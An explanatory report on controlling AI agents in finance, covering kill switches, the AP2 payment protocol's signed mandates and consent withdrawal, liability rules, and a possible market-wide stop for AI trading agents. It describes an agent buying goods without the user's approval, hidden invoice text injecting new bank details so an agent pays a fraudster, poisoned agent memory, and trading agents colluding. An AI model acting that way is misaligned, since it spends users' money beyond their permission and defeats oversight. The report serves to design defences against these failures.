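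The kill-switch rule in RTS 6 also shows that a binding rule can require a result and let firms choose the switches and procedures. A supervisor could set a similar test for agents. For example, it could require a bank to show that one named person can halt every agent in a workflow within two minutes, that staff can continue the essential work by hand, and that the bank has tried both in the past year. A small firm with one low-risk agent could pass in an afternoon, but a large bank would need more work, mainly because it would first have to find all its agents.

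## Payments by AI agents: limits set in advance and consent that can be withdrawn

A bank can keep staff on duty to halt its agents, but a consumer may be asleep when an agent buys a pair of shoes after waiting for the price to drop. Much of the consumer's control therefore has to come from limits set beforehand. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a set of technical rules for recording those limits and letting shops and payment companies check them. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops standards for signing in without passwords.

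Agents still do little of people's shopping. The British department store John Lewis puts searches from AI agents at 2.5%, up from 0.3% a year earlier, according to *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from the London think tank RUSI. But agents have already bought things without approval. In February 2025, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler reported that he had asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for $31.43, including fees. OpenAI had trained Operator to ask before placing an order, but the shop had no way to check whether it had asked.

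### What a signed mandate records

Under AP2, an agent must show a mandate, a digital record of what a person authorised. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the agent shows it to the merchant. The Payment Mandate covers the amount, the payee and the card or account. It goes to the credential provider (the company, such as a digital wallet provider, that holds the user's payment details), the merchant's payment processor and sometimes the card network.

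The agent drafts both mandates. The user reads them on a "trusted surface", such as a wallet app, which must not use a language model. When the user confirms, for example with a fingerprint, the trusted surface adds a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but others can check. If the agent later changes the price or the item, the signature no longer matches.

In AP2, a user who is present sees the final basket and signs a closed mandate for that exact purchase. A user who will be away signs an open mandate, which contains limits instead of a final basket. When the agent finds a purchase within those limits, it signs a closed mandate with its own key and presents both mandates. The open mandate identifies the agent's key, so a thief who copied the mandate couldn't use it without that key.

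The merchant can verify that the basket is the one it offered and that the mandate allows those items from that shop. The credential provider and the network can verify that the amount, payee and card are within the limits. None of them can tell whether the user still wants the items or whether the price is good.

AP2 requires ordinary code, not a language model, to carry out these checks, so the limits work like an external stop on the agent. Its designers treat every agent as a possible attacker because they assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads contains hidden instructions.

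The signature is weaker evidence of consent than it looks, though. In one of AP2's two trust models, the company that provides the agent also runs the trusted surface and signs on the user's behalf. If the user later denied agreeing to a purchase, the main evidence against them would come from the company whose agent made it.

### One purchase, from consent to delivery

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes sample mandates for a pair of gold sneakers. Suppose a user, Nadia, signs them to let an agent buy one pair in women's size 9 from one named shop for up to $200. Her permission expires after an hour. The agent finds the sneakers for $199.

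According to the timestamps in the sample, the agent signs the payment 13 seconds after Nadia's permission begins. The one-hour expiry limits how long the agent can look, but it doesn't guarantee her an hour to change her mind.

| Stage | How Nadia can stop the purchase |
|---|---|
| The agent is still looking | Cancel the task in the agent's app |
| The agent has signed, but the credential provider has not released a payment token (a substitute for the card number) | Ask the provider to refuse the payment |
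| The provider has released the token, but the card issuer has not approved the payment | Ask the provider or network to invalidate the token, if it can |
| The issuer has approved the payment, but the shop has not sent the shoes | Ask the shop to cancel the order |
| The shop has sent the shoes | Return them for a refund, or dispute the charge |

Once the issuer approves the payment, no one can block it, and Nadia depends on the shop. But software handles the middle stages, probably within seconds, so her last realistic chance to stop the payment is before the agent signs.

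If the shop won't help, she can ask her bank for a chargeback, which reverses a card payment under the network's rules. Chargebacks cover problems such as fraud or goods that never arrive, but not a change of mind. The mandates can help either side in a dispute, by showing that she ordered size 9 when the shop sent size 8, or that she authorised a purchase she now regrets.

AP2 also allows payment methods that send money straight to the merchant, and one of its code samples pays in cryptocurrency. Once such a transfer settles, no card network can reverse it. Nadia can ask the shop for a refund, but if the recipient is a fraudster, she will probably get nothing.

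A buyer's right to return something an agent bought depends on the item and where the buyer lives. Consumers in the EU and the UK can return most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, but not tickets for an event on a fixed date. AP2's documentation describes buying concert tickets for up to $1,000 as a typical job for an unattended agent. The United States has no general federal right to return online purchases, although the shop in the sample accepts returns for 30 days.

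### Getting a withdrawal to everyone who needs it

Suppose the agent is still looking after 20 minutes, and Nadia decides she can't afford the shoes. Version 0.2 of AP2 defines no message for revoking a signed mandate, and none of its four standard error codes means that the user has withdrawn consent. The documentation recommends that agents give users a way to manage their active mandates, keep those mandates short and send notifications, but it doesn't say how a user could manage mandates from a separate wallet app. Nadia therefore has to tell three parties by other means that she has withdrawn her consent.

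The agent has to stop looking and delete the mandate. If its provider also disables the agent's key, the open mandate becomes useless, because no one else can sign a purchase under it. Disabling the key is the closest thing AP2 has to a kill switch, but Nadia can't do it herself.

**The credential provider** can refuse to release the money. But under AP2 the agent doesn't show the provider the open mandate until it is ready to pay, so the provider may have no record of the permission Nadia wants to cancel. She may have to block every payment from that agent or freeze her card.

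**The merchant** usually knows nothing until the agent reaches the checkout. After that, it can refuse or cancel the order.

The credential provider should be notified first, as the payment gateway is when a firm halts a payment run. AP2 allows an agent to present its mandate again after a rejection, so if only the merchant were notified and Nadia had approved several shops, the agent could respond to the refusal by trying the next one.

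If Nadia's withdrawal of consent reaches the agent after the provider has released the token, the purchase may still go through. If it does, the agent's app should tell her and show the order number and return deadline, because "task cancelled" would make her think she hadn't bought anything.

Withdrawing consent is even harder when several agents are involved, because version 0.2 does not cover passing a mandate from one shopping agent to another. If Nadia's main agent hands the search to a specialist agent, the two providers need their own way to pass on her permission and any withdrawal of it.

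### What limits can do, and what gets past them

A spending limit caps the loss even if nobody notices a fault. Suppose Nadia lets an agent buy running gear once a month for a year, at up to $200 each time. The most she can lose is $2,400. AP2 supports adding a total budget, and a budget of $1,000 would reduce her maximum loss to that amount.

AP2 can also limit the items, the payees, the payment date and how often the agent may buy. If a merchant or payment company doesn't recognise a limit, it must reject the mandate. A merchant that is unsure what the user wants can require the user to come back and confirm.

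A list of permitted shops would help against a fraud that RUSI describes. After the British shoe brand Russell & Bromley closed its website in 2026, criminals set up copies. In June a scam-checking service found that ChatGPT included some of these fake shops in its answers to shopping questions. An agent restricted to the genuine websites of a few other shops couldn't have paid the fake ones. But the agent drafts the list, so it could put a fake address beside a familiar name, and a user in a hurry might well approve it.

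AP2's documentation acknowledges that an agent can make a poor choice within its limits. Nadia's agent could pay $199 for shoes that another shop sells for $120, or choose a pair she can't return. A cap closer to the usual price would reduce the overpayment, but the agent might then find nothing to buy.

A cap on each payment also doesn't prevent two payments. If the agent used the same permission for two $199 orders at once, each would pass the $200 check. AP2 prohibits this, but makes the agent's own software mainly responsible for preventing it. Credential providers, networks and processors can choose to reject overlapping orders. Rejecting them should be mandatory, since AP2 assumes the agent might be an attacker.

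Expiry dates involve a trade-off as well. AP2 recommends the shortest period that lets the agent finish its task, but an agent waiting for a price to drop could need two months. Nadia could sign one 60-day mandate, or sign a 5-day mandate and renew it 11 times. With the short mandates, a forgotten task ends within five days, but by the eighth renewal she may be approving them without reading, as users of coding agents often seem to do.

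### Weaknesses when nobody is watching

In *SoK*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 142 papers, protocol documents and other sources on the security of agents that handle money. They describe 12 ways a failure in one part of such a system can cause harm in another. The most pressing start when an attacker controls something the agent relies on, such as a web page, a tool or a supplier's software. The attacker can then get the agent to make a payment that looks properly authorised.

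Other attacks work slowly. If an attacker corrupts the notes an agent keeps between sessions, the agent may keep making bad choices long after the attack. Small losses can also add up without breaking any limit. An agent that overpays by $5 on each of 40 purchases costs its user $200, even though every purchase passes its checks. A person making the same purchases might notice the overpayment after the third or fourth.

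Mao and colleagues recommend keeping control of the money separate from the model's reasoning, enforcing spending limits where payments are signed, and monitoring totals over days or weeks. AP2 covers much of the first two recommendations. A monthly summary comparing what the agent paid with prices elsewhere would help with the monitoring.

The survey is more useful on these general weaknesses than on particular protocols. It describes AP2 as supporting escrow, in which a third party holds the money until both sides are satisfied, but version 0.2 of the protocol does not define it. Mao and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the 12 routes are speculative.

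### Who bears the loss

AP2 supplies evidence when a payment goes wrong, but the law and the card networks' rules determine who bears the loss. Legislators wrote the main payment laws with human payers in mind.

| | Payment that nobody authorised | Agent exceeds the user's permission | Agent pays a fraudster by bank transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Mostly the bank or card issuer, if the user reports it in time | Probably the user, until they notify the bank | Usually the user, if the payment counts as authorised |
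| UK | Normally the bank | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| EU | Normally the bank | Unsettled | Usually the user, if the payment counts as authorised |

In the United States, a consumer's liability for unauthorised credit card use is at most $50. For debit cards and bank accounts it can be higher, depending on how quickly the consumer reports the problem. But under the official interpretation of the federal rules for those accounts, a consumer who gives someone else access is fully liable if that person exceeds their authority, until the consumer tells the bank that the permission has ended. The interpretation gives family members and co-workers as examples, and it is not clear that it extends to software. If it does, a user who cancels an agent's permission in its app would remain liable for its payments until they also told the bank.

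EU and UK law lets a payer withdraw consent to a series of payments, after which any further payment in the series is unauthorised. A single payment can be revoked only up to a certain point, which for a card payment is generally when the payer gives the merchant consent. The law doesn't specify whether an absent user gives that consent by signing the open mandate or only when the agent completes the purchase. The second reading makes more sense, because there is no payment order to revoke until the agent completes the purchase.

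EU law also gives payers eight weeks to reclaim some payments that a merchant initiated, provided they had not agreed to an exact amount and the charge was higher than they could reasonably have expected. A payer who approved a cap of $200 would struggle to argue that $199 was unexpected, which is another reason not to set a generous cap.

RUSI gives a hypothetical example under UK law of a small business whose agent pays invoices below £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden text that gives new bank details, and the agent pays. The bank can argue that the payment doesn't qualify for a refund as unauthorised, because the owner authorised it by giving the agent that job. Since October 2024, UK banks have also had to reimburse many victims of fraud who authorised a transfer themselves, but those rules cover fraudsters who deceive "a consumer" and don't mention software. The business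 could therefore be left without a refund under either set of rules.

RUSI notes that permission to pay existing suppliers at verified bank details is much narrower than permission to choose whom to pay. If the owner had given only the narrower permission, and software outside the model had enforced it, the payment would have failed. The £1,000 limit capped the loss on each invoice but did not prevent the fraud.

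### What regulators and card networks are working on

In October 2026 the UK's FCA was planning a framework to cover agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and the execution of payments (PYMNTS, *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance*, 2026). In November it set out its expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Its main concern is agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investments (Albu, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, 2026). Some of these products may need authorisation at launch, and others may need it later as they change. The regulator also wants agents to have clear limits that protect consumers (O’Hanlon, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, 2026).

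EU lawmakers reached a provisional deal on new payment rules in November 2025. The rules would extend refunds to people deceived by someone posing as their bank, but a business whose AI agent paid a false invoice might not qualify.

EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for payment cards, has asked for comments on a draft framework for card payments by agents. The framework would let the companies involved in a payment look up what the consumer had authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). A shared record like this could also solve much of the withdrawal problem. If Nadia could mark her permission as withdrawn in her banking app, and every company had to check the record before approving a payment, she wouldn't have to contact the agent, the wallet and the shop separately.

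## A market-wide stop: the Bank of England's proposal

In June 2026 Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, raised the possibility of a market-wide stop. A shopper can withdraw one agent's permission and a bank can halt its own agents, but neither can do much if agents at a hundred firms sell the same shares at once, each within its own limits.

### What Breeden said

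In *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June 2026 at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra, Breeden warned that AI agents could amplify volatility in a stressed market if they responded similarly to the same prompts or triggers. The danger would be greater if the agents' objectives had drifted from the original ones.

The Bank is running simulations with other central banks, and Breeden listed three questions that this work could explore: whether markets that use AI agents are resilient enough, whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals, and whether authorities need guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches". These guardrails would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown, but Breeden did not propose a switch. At the time, trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, though Breeden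 expected that this could change quickly.

Breeden also said that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action "is unlikely to be realistic". If an agent places 200 orders a minute and a person needs 10 seconds to check each one, the firm needs 34 people to keep up with a single agent.

The idea was still at an early stage in late 2026. In September the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, 2026). A kill switch can cover a single system or firm, so he wasn't necessarily endorsing a market-wide stop. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the whole financial system, discussed AI agents again in November. It stressed access controls, monitoring and rigorous testing, and its discussion of agents did not mention a market-wide stop (Bank of England, *Financial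 Policy Committee Record*, 2026).

### How price-based halts work

The United States already has a market-wide circuit breaker for shares. It compares the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, with the previous day's close.

| Fall in the index | Level, if it closed at 6,000 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 5,580 | Trading pauses for 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| 13% | 5,220 | Trading pauses for another 15 minutes, with the same exception |
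| 20% | 4,800 | Trading ends for the day |

In March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread, the 7% threshold halted trading on four days. British and European exchanges mostly pause trading in single shares instead, so a market-wide stop would be a bigger change in London than in New York.

A halt of this kind needs only one public number, so nobody has to work out why prices fell. It stops everyone, including people who were buying. A halt aimed at AI agents would be more selective but would need much more information.

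| | Halt based on prices | Halt aimed at AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An index falls by a set percentage | Evidence that faulty or very similar agents are causing harm |
| Who stops | Everyone | Agents, or agents that use a particular model |
| What the operator must know | The index level | Which orders come from agents, and what would happen without them |
| Can it act before a large fall? | No | Yes, if the evidence arrives in time |
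| Likely mistake | Halting a fall that has a good reason | Halting the wrong traders |

The second kind is attractive mainly because it allows early action. Agents could seriously damage a single bond or a small company's shares without moving an index by 7%. They could also push prices too high, and the American rule covers only falls.

### Finding the agents

EU trading rules, which the UK has kept, require firms to be able to trace each order to an algorithm. But an algorithm's name doesn't show whether a language model chose the trade, or which one. Exchanges would need an extra label on each order, and firms would have to update it when they changed models.

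Even accurate labels on agents' orders would miss some of the agents' influence. Suppose agents at ten firms read the same report, and each advises its firm to sell a bank's shares. Human traders follow the advice and the price falls. The agents caused the fall, but none of the orders is labelled as an agent's. Firms have mostly used autonomous AI for tasks like research, so a switch that blocked only agents' orders would have missed much of what agents were doing in mid-2026.

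The operator would also need to know whether the agents were buying or selling. In the invented example below, the total buy and sell orders are the same in both cases, but the agents behave differently.

| Orders per minute | Agents mostly selling | Agents on both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Total sell orders | £100m | £100m |
| Total buy orders | £80m | £80m |
| Agents' share of the selling | £60m | £60m |
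| Agents' share of the buying | £20m | £50m |
| After the agents stop | £40m selling, £60m buying | £40m selling, £30m buying |

In the first case, stopping the agents leaves more buyers than sellers, and the price will probably recover. In the second, stopping the agents reduces buy orders from 80p to 75p for every £1 of sell orders. It also makes the market much thinner, so each remaining sale is likely to move the price further.

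### Who would press the switch, and on what evidence

No single organisation is an obvious choice.

| Candidate | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The exchange | It sees its own orders and can block them at once | Agents may be trading elsewhere too |
| The markets regulator | It can ask many firms for information | It would struggle to decide within minutes |
| The central bank | It considers the whole financial system | Its intervention could itself alarm traders |
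| The model's supplier | It can cut off many firms together | It would also stop unrelated work, and can't cut off models that firms run themselves |

Central banks and regulators usually act more slowly than a crash unfolds. *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* (Commons) reports that Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, told a parliamentary committee in October 2025 that the Bank would tend to raise concerns first with the firms involved and then with regulators. That suits a risk that builds up over months, but in a ten-minute crash the decision would have to come from a rule agreed beforehand.

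An official would also find it hard to tell whether an agent is faulty. If a large bank announces huge losses, a thousand agents may sell its shares within seconds, and they may all be right to do so. The official would see almost the same orders if the agents had misread an old article. At Knight Capital, the customers' orders showed that the router's trades were wrong, but there is no equivalent record of which trades should have happened across a whole market.

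An alarm is even more likely to be false when the event it detects is rare. Suppose faulty agents cause a serious crash on one trading day in 2,500, or about once in ten years. Suppose also that a detection system catches 90% of such crashes and gives a false alarm on 1% of other days. Over 2,500 days, it would produce about 25 false alarms and, on average, 0.9 correct ones. For half of its alarms to be correct, it could give a false alarm only about once in 2,800 days. If false alarms were more frequent, a switch triggered by the system would mostly stop healthy markets.

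A false alarm does less harm if the response is to limit trading rather than stop it, and Breeden's wording covers both. An exchange could, for example, cap the value of orders that each firm's agents send per minute. This resembles the staged move from autonomous to human operation that the Financial Stability Board describes for single firms. If the alarm were false, the agents would have traded slowly for a while but would not have abandoned their positions.

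### What the simulations show so far

The Bank's main source of evidence will be Project Logos, which it is running with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). The project places language-model agents in a simulated market as portfolio managers and compares their choices with those of managers that follow fixed rules (BIS, *Project Logos*, 2026). It studies how the agents interpret information and respond to constraints, and what makes their decisions more or less alike. BIS's poster, also titled *Project Logos*, lists exploring interventions among the project's aims.

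BIS listed the project as ongoing in June 2026 and gave no results. The comparison with rule-based managers is useful because it could show whether language models herd more than existing software does. But allocating a portfolio is slower than reacting to a crash, so the project may provide little evidence about a switch that has to work within seconds.

A study from September 2026 already has results on how agents can damage a financial system together. For *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) put seven language models through three simulated situations:

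- **Bank run.** Fifteen depositors decide in each of 12 rounds whether to withdraw. If too many do, the bank has to sell assets cheaply and may fail.
- **Debt rollover.** Eight creditors' loans to one borrower come due in four waves. Creditors who demand repayment early leave less for the others.
- **Crowdfunding.** Fifteen investors can each pledge one unit to a project, which needs 14 units to launch. If it doesn't launch, they get their pledges back.

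In the first two, the agents all do well if they all wait, but one that expects others to leave has a reason to leave first. In the basic version, the agents could not communicate. Each saw its own position and the overall state of the bank, borrower or project one round late.

Fu and colleagues then tried three ways for agents to commit themselves. In the first, the bank, borrower or founder offered to pay agents that promised to stay. In the second, it asked for the same promise without payment, and agents could leave after giving notice. In the third, the participants formed a coalition themselves. Joining was voluntary, but once an agent committed its money, the simulation software blocked withdrawals until the commitment ended. Like an external stop, this block did not depend on the model's later output.

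| Share of runs that succeeded | No mechanism | Paid promise | Unpaid agreement | Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank survives | 23% | 54% | 71% | 74% |
| Borrower repays | 17% | 51% | 63% | 57% |
| Project launches | 77% | 97% | 86% | 86% |

Paying the agents worked best for launching projects but worst for preventing runs and defaults. One reason is that the promised payments added to what the bank or borrower owed, so it made fewer offers.

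The averages hide large differences between models. The next table shows how many of five runs succeeded for each model, first without any mechanism and then with the mechanism that worked best for it.

| Model | Bank run: none | Bank run: best | Debt: none | Debt: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-sol | 0 | 1 (agreement or coalition) | 0 | 2 (paid promise) |
| GPT-terra | 0 | 2 (paid promise or agreement) | 0 | 1 (agreement) |
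| Claude Sonnet | 0 | 5 (coalition) | 3 | 5 (any) |
| GLM | 0 | 5 (any) | 0 | 5 (any) |
| Qwen | 1 | 5 (agreement or coalition) | 1 | 5 (agreement) |
| DeepSeek | 5 | 5 (any) | 0 | 4 (coalition) |
| MiniMax | 2 | 5 (agreement or coalition) | 2 | 5 (agreement) |

DeepSeek never caused a bank run, but it defaulted on the debt every time until a coalition was available. A regulator that tested it only as a depositor would have passed it. The two GPT models remained fragile in both situations under every mechanism. In crowdfunding, Claude Sonnet launched the project only when the founder paid for commitments, and then it did so in all five runs.

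The most useful result for a market-wide stop is that, without a mechanism, 26 of the 29 debt failures happened before the borrower's first assets paid out. When agents had committed more than 45% of the money within three rounds, 82% of runs succeeded, compared with 37% when they had committed 10% or less. Early commitment may not explain the whole gap, because models that tend to commit may also be less likely to rush to withdraw. Still, a stop that waits for visible damage could easily come after agents have started rushing to withdraw.

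These results don't show that AI agents would crash a real market. Fu and colleagues deliberately chose settings in which uncoordinated agents were likely to fail, and had no human comparison group. The same model played every role in a run, so the agents were more alike than traders at different firms would be. Each combination had only five runs. The study also tested mechanisms closer to an advance agreement that each participant will leave some of its money in place, not a trading halt.

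Such agreements could raise collusion concerns in trading. Hall warned in November 2026 that autonomous trading agents could collude, threaten liquidity and amplify volatility (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). If competitors' agents privately agreed not to sell, they might calm a market but might also be rigging it. An exchange or regulator would therefore have to write and publish the terms.

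### The case for leaving people out

A person probably can't order a stop that has to arrive within seconds. *Illusion of Control*, a paper from a 2025 workshop at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, argues more generally that people think too slowly, and have too little attention, to supervise AI in finance that acts at market speed. A rule that requires a human in the loop may then reassure a regulator without giving anyone real control.

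The paper recommends three automatic safeguards instead. Circuit breakers would adjust to conditions, constraints set before a model is approved for use would limit what it may do, and agents would monitor themselves and refer only ambiguous cases to people. The paper's argument draws on research into human attention and on past failures, including the one at Knight Capital and the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010.

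The flash crash is the better of the two examples. American share prices plunged that afternoon and recovered most of the loss within minutes. During the fall, an automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the main S&P 500 futures contract for five seconds, faster than any committee could have ordered it. According to the joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, selling pressure eased, buyers returned, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed.

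Knight's case is more mixed. An automatic cap would have acted far sooner than the firm's staff did, but a lack of instructions explains their delay better than slow human attention does.

Self-monitoring is the weakest of the three recommendations because an agent that is confident in a mistaken decision will not refer it to a person, and agents that share a model may all miss the same problem.

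### What people would still decide

Even when software halts trading during a crash without human involvement, people still make most of the important decisions. For example, they choose whether the threshold is 5% or 7%, which affects every later halt. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control, which can happen beforehand or in real time, from oversight. A limit that people set last year is still a form of human control, even if software applies it today.

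*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the term "over the loop" for people who set a system's objectives and review its overall performance, much like a human in command. It notes that they notice individual harm late, and recommends adding closer oversight where more is at stake. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of trading agents, finds a similar arrangement in many realistic uses, where people step in after a large change in position, a sudden shift in market conditions or a tool failure.

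People also have to decide when trading restarts. After a 15-minute pause, an agent with the same instructions and the same news will probably make the same trade. The pause helps only if people use it to find the agents that drove the fall, correct or limit them, and let the others return. Fifteen minutes is not long for this, given that Citigroup took nearly 14 minutes to notice and cancel one mistaken order of its own. Exchanges could let agents back in stages, starting with those that had been buying, and keep a cap on the rest until their firms have checked them.

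Finally, a market-wide switch could blur who is responsible for AI trading losses. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* reports that officials from the Bank and the Financial Stability Board have called human checks on individual outputs inadequate and want firms to assign responsibility for the whole process. Hall warned in 2024 that heads of trading would be held responsible if AI trading strategies went wrong, according to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*. But if an exchange stops a firm's agent halfway through a trade and the firm loses money, each can blame the other. The rules would need to settle in advance who bears that loss.

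*Illusion of Control* is therefore right about the seconds in which a crash develops, but its argument doesn't apply to the months before or the hours after. Even its plan leaves ambiguous cases to people, and there may be many such cases during a crash.

### What a halt would cost

**Lost liquidity.** A market is liquid when traders can buy or sell quickly without moving the price much. In the flash crash, many firms' automated systems paused when prices fell sharply. Each pause protected one firm, but together the pauses removed buyers and sellers from the market. Some shares briefly traded for a penny, even after the futures price had begun to recover. A switch that stopped every AI agent would withdraw liquidity in the same way, and the damage would increase with agents' share of trading.

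**Unhedged positions.** A market halt can interrupt a hedge, as stopping a single firm's workflow can. Suppose a bank's agent is selling futures to protect against a fall in share prices and has £40 million left to sell when the halt begins. If trading resumes 5% lower, the bank takes a £2 million loss that the completed hedge would have offset.

A halt aimed only at agents could be worse for this bank than a general one. In a general halt, nobody can trade the futures, so prices may be little changed when the market reopens. In a selective halt, people at other firms keep trading, and the price can fall while the bank's agent is stopped. The rules could exempt orders that reduce risk, but a faulty agent might then mislabel its ordinary sales as hedges. A safer exception would let a named person at the bank place the hedge by hand.

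Traders who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it, which can make the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect. Suppose an agent plans to sell £60 million of shares over an hour, at £1 million a minute. The market is down 6%, and the agent calculates that a halt at 7% is likely, so it sells everything in five minutes, at £12 million a minute. If agents at 20 firms do the same, their combined selling rises from £20 million to £240 million a minute, and the halt becomes almost certain.

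The best-known warning comes from China, where a new rule in January 2016 paused trading for 15 minutes when the main share index fell 5% and closed the market for the day at 7%. The index reached both thresholds on the first trading day and again three days later, when the market closed less than half an hour after opening. The regulator then suspended the rule. Because the thresholds were so close together, anyone who had failed to sell before the pause had good reason to sell quickly afterwards. But Chinese shares were already under pressure, so it's unclear from this episode how much of the fall the rule caused.

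American evidence is mixed. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the four market-wide halts of March 2020 appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm, although the exchanges were assessing their own rule. A 1994 study by Charles Lee, Mark Ready and Paul Seguin compared halts in single shares on the New York Stock Exchange with similar periods in which prices had moved as much but trading had continued. On the first full trading day after a halt, volume was 230% higher than after those periods, and volatility was 50% to 115% higher. The halts clearly didn't calm trading, although part of the difference may be because exchanges halt shares when the news is especially confusing.

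All this research concerns halts that apply to all traders. Nobody has yet shown how a market behaves when one kind of trader has to stop and the rest continue. Project Logos or a similar simulation could test this by stopping the language-model managers while the rule-based ones keep trading.

Keeping the trigger secret would make it harder for traders to sell before a stop, but they would try to guess it, and a rumour that officials were about to stop the agents could set off the selling. A speed limit gives traders less reason to rush than a full stop, because an agent that misses the first few minutes can still sell afterwards. It also lets traders keep hedging, though more slowly. On the present evidence, the Bank would do better to test a speed limit before testing a switch that turns off every agent.
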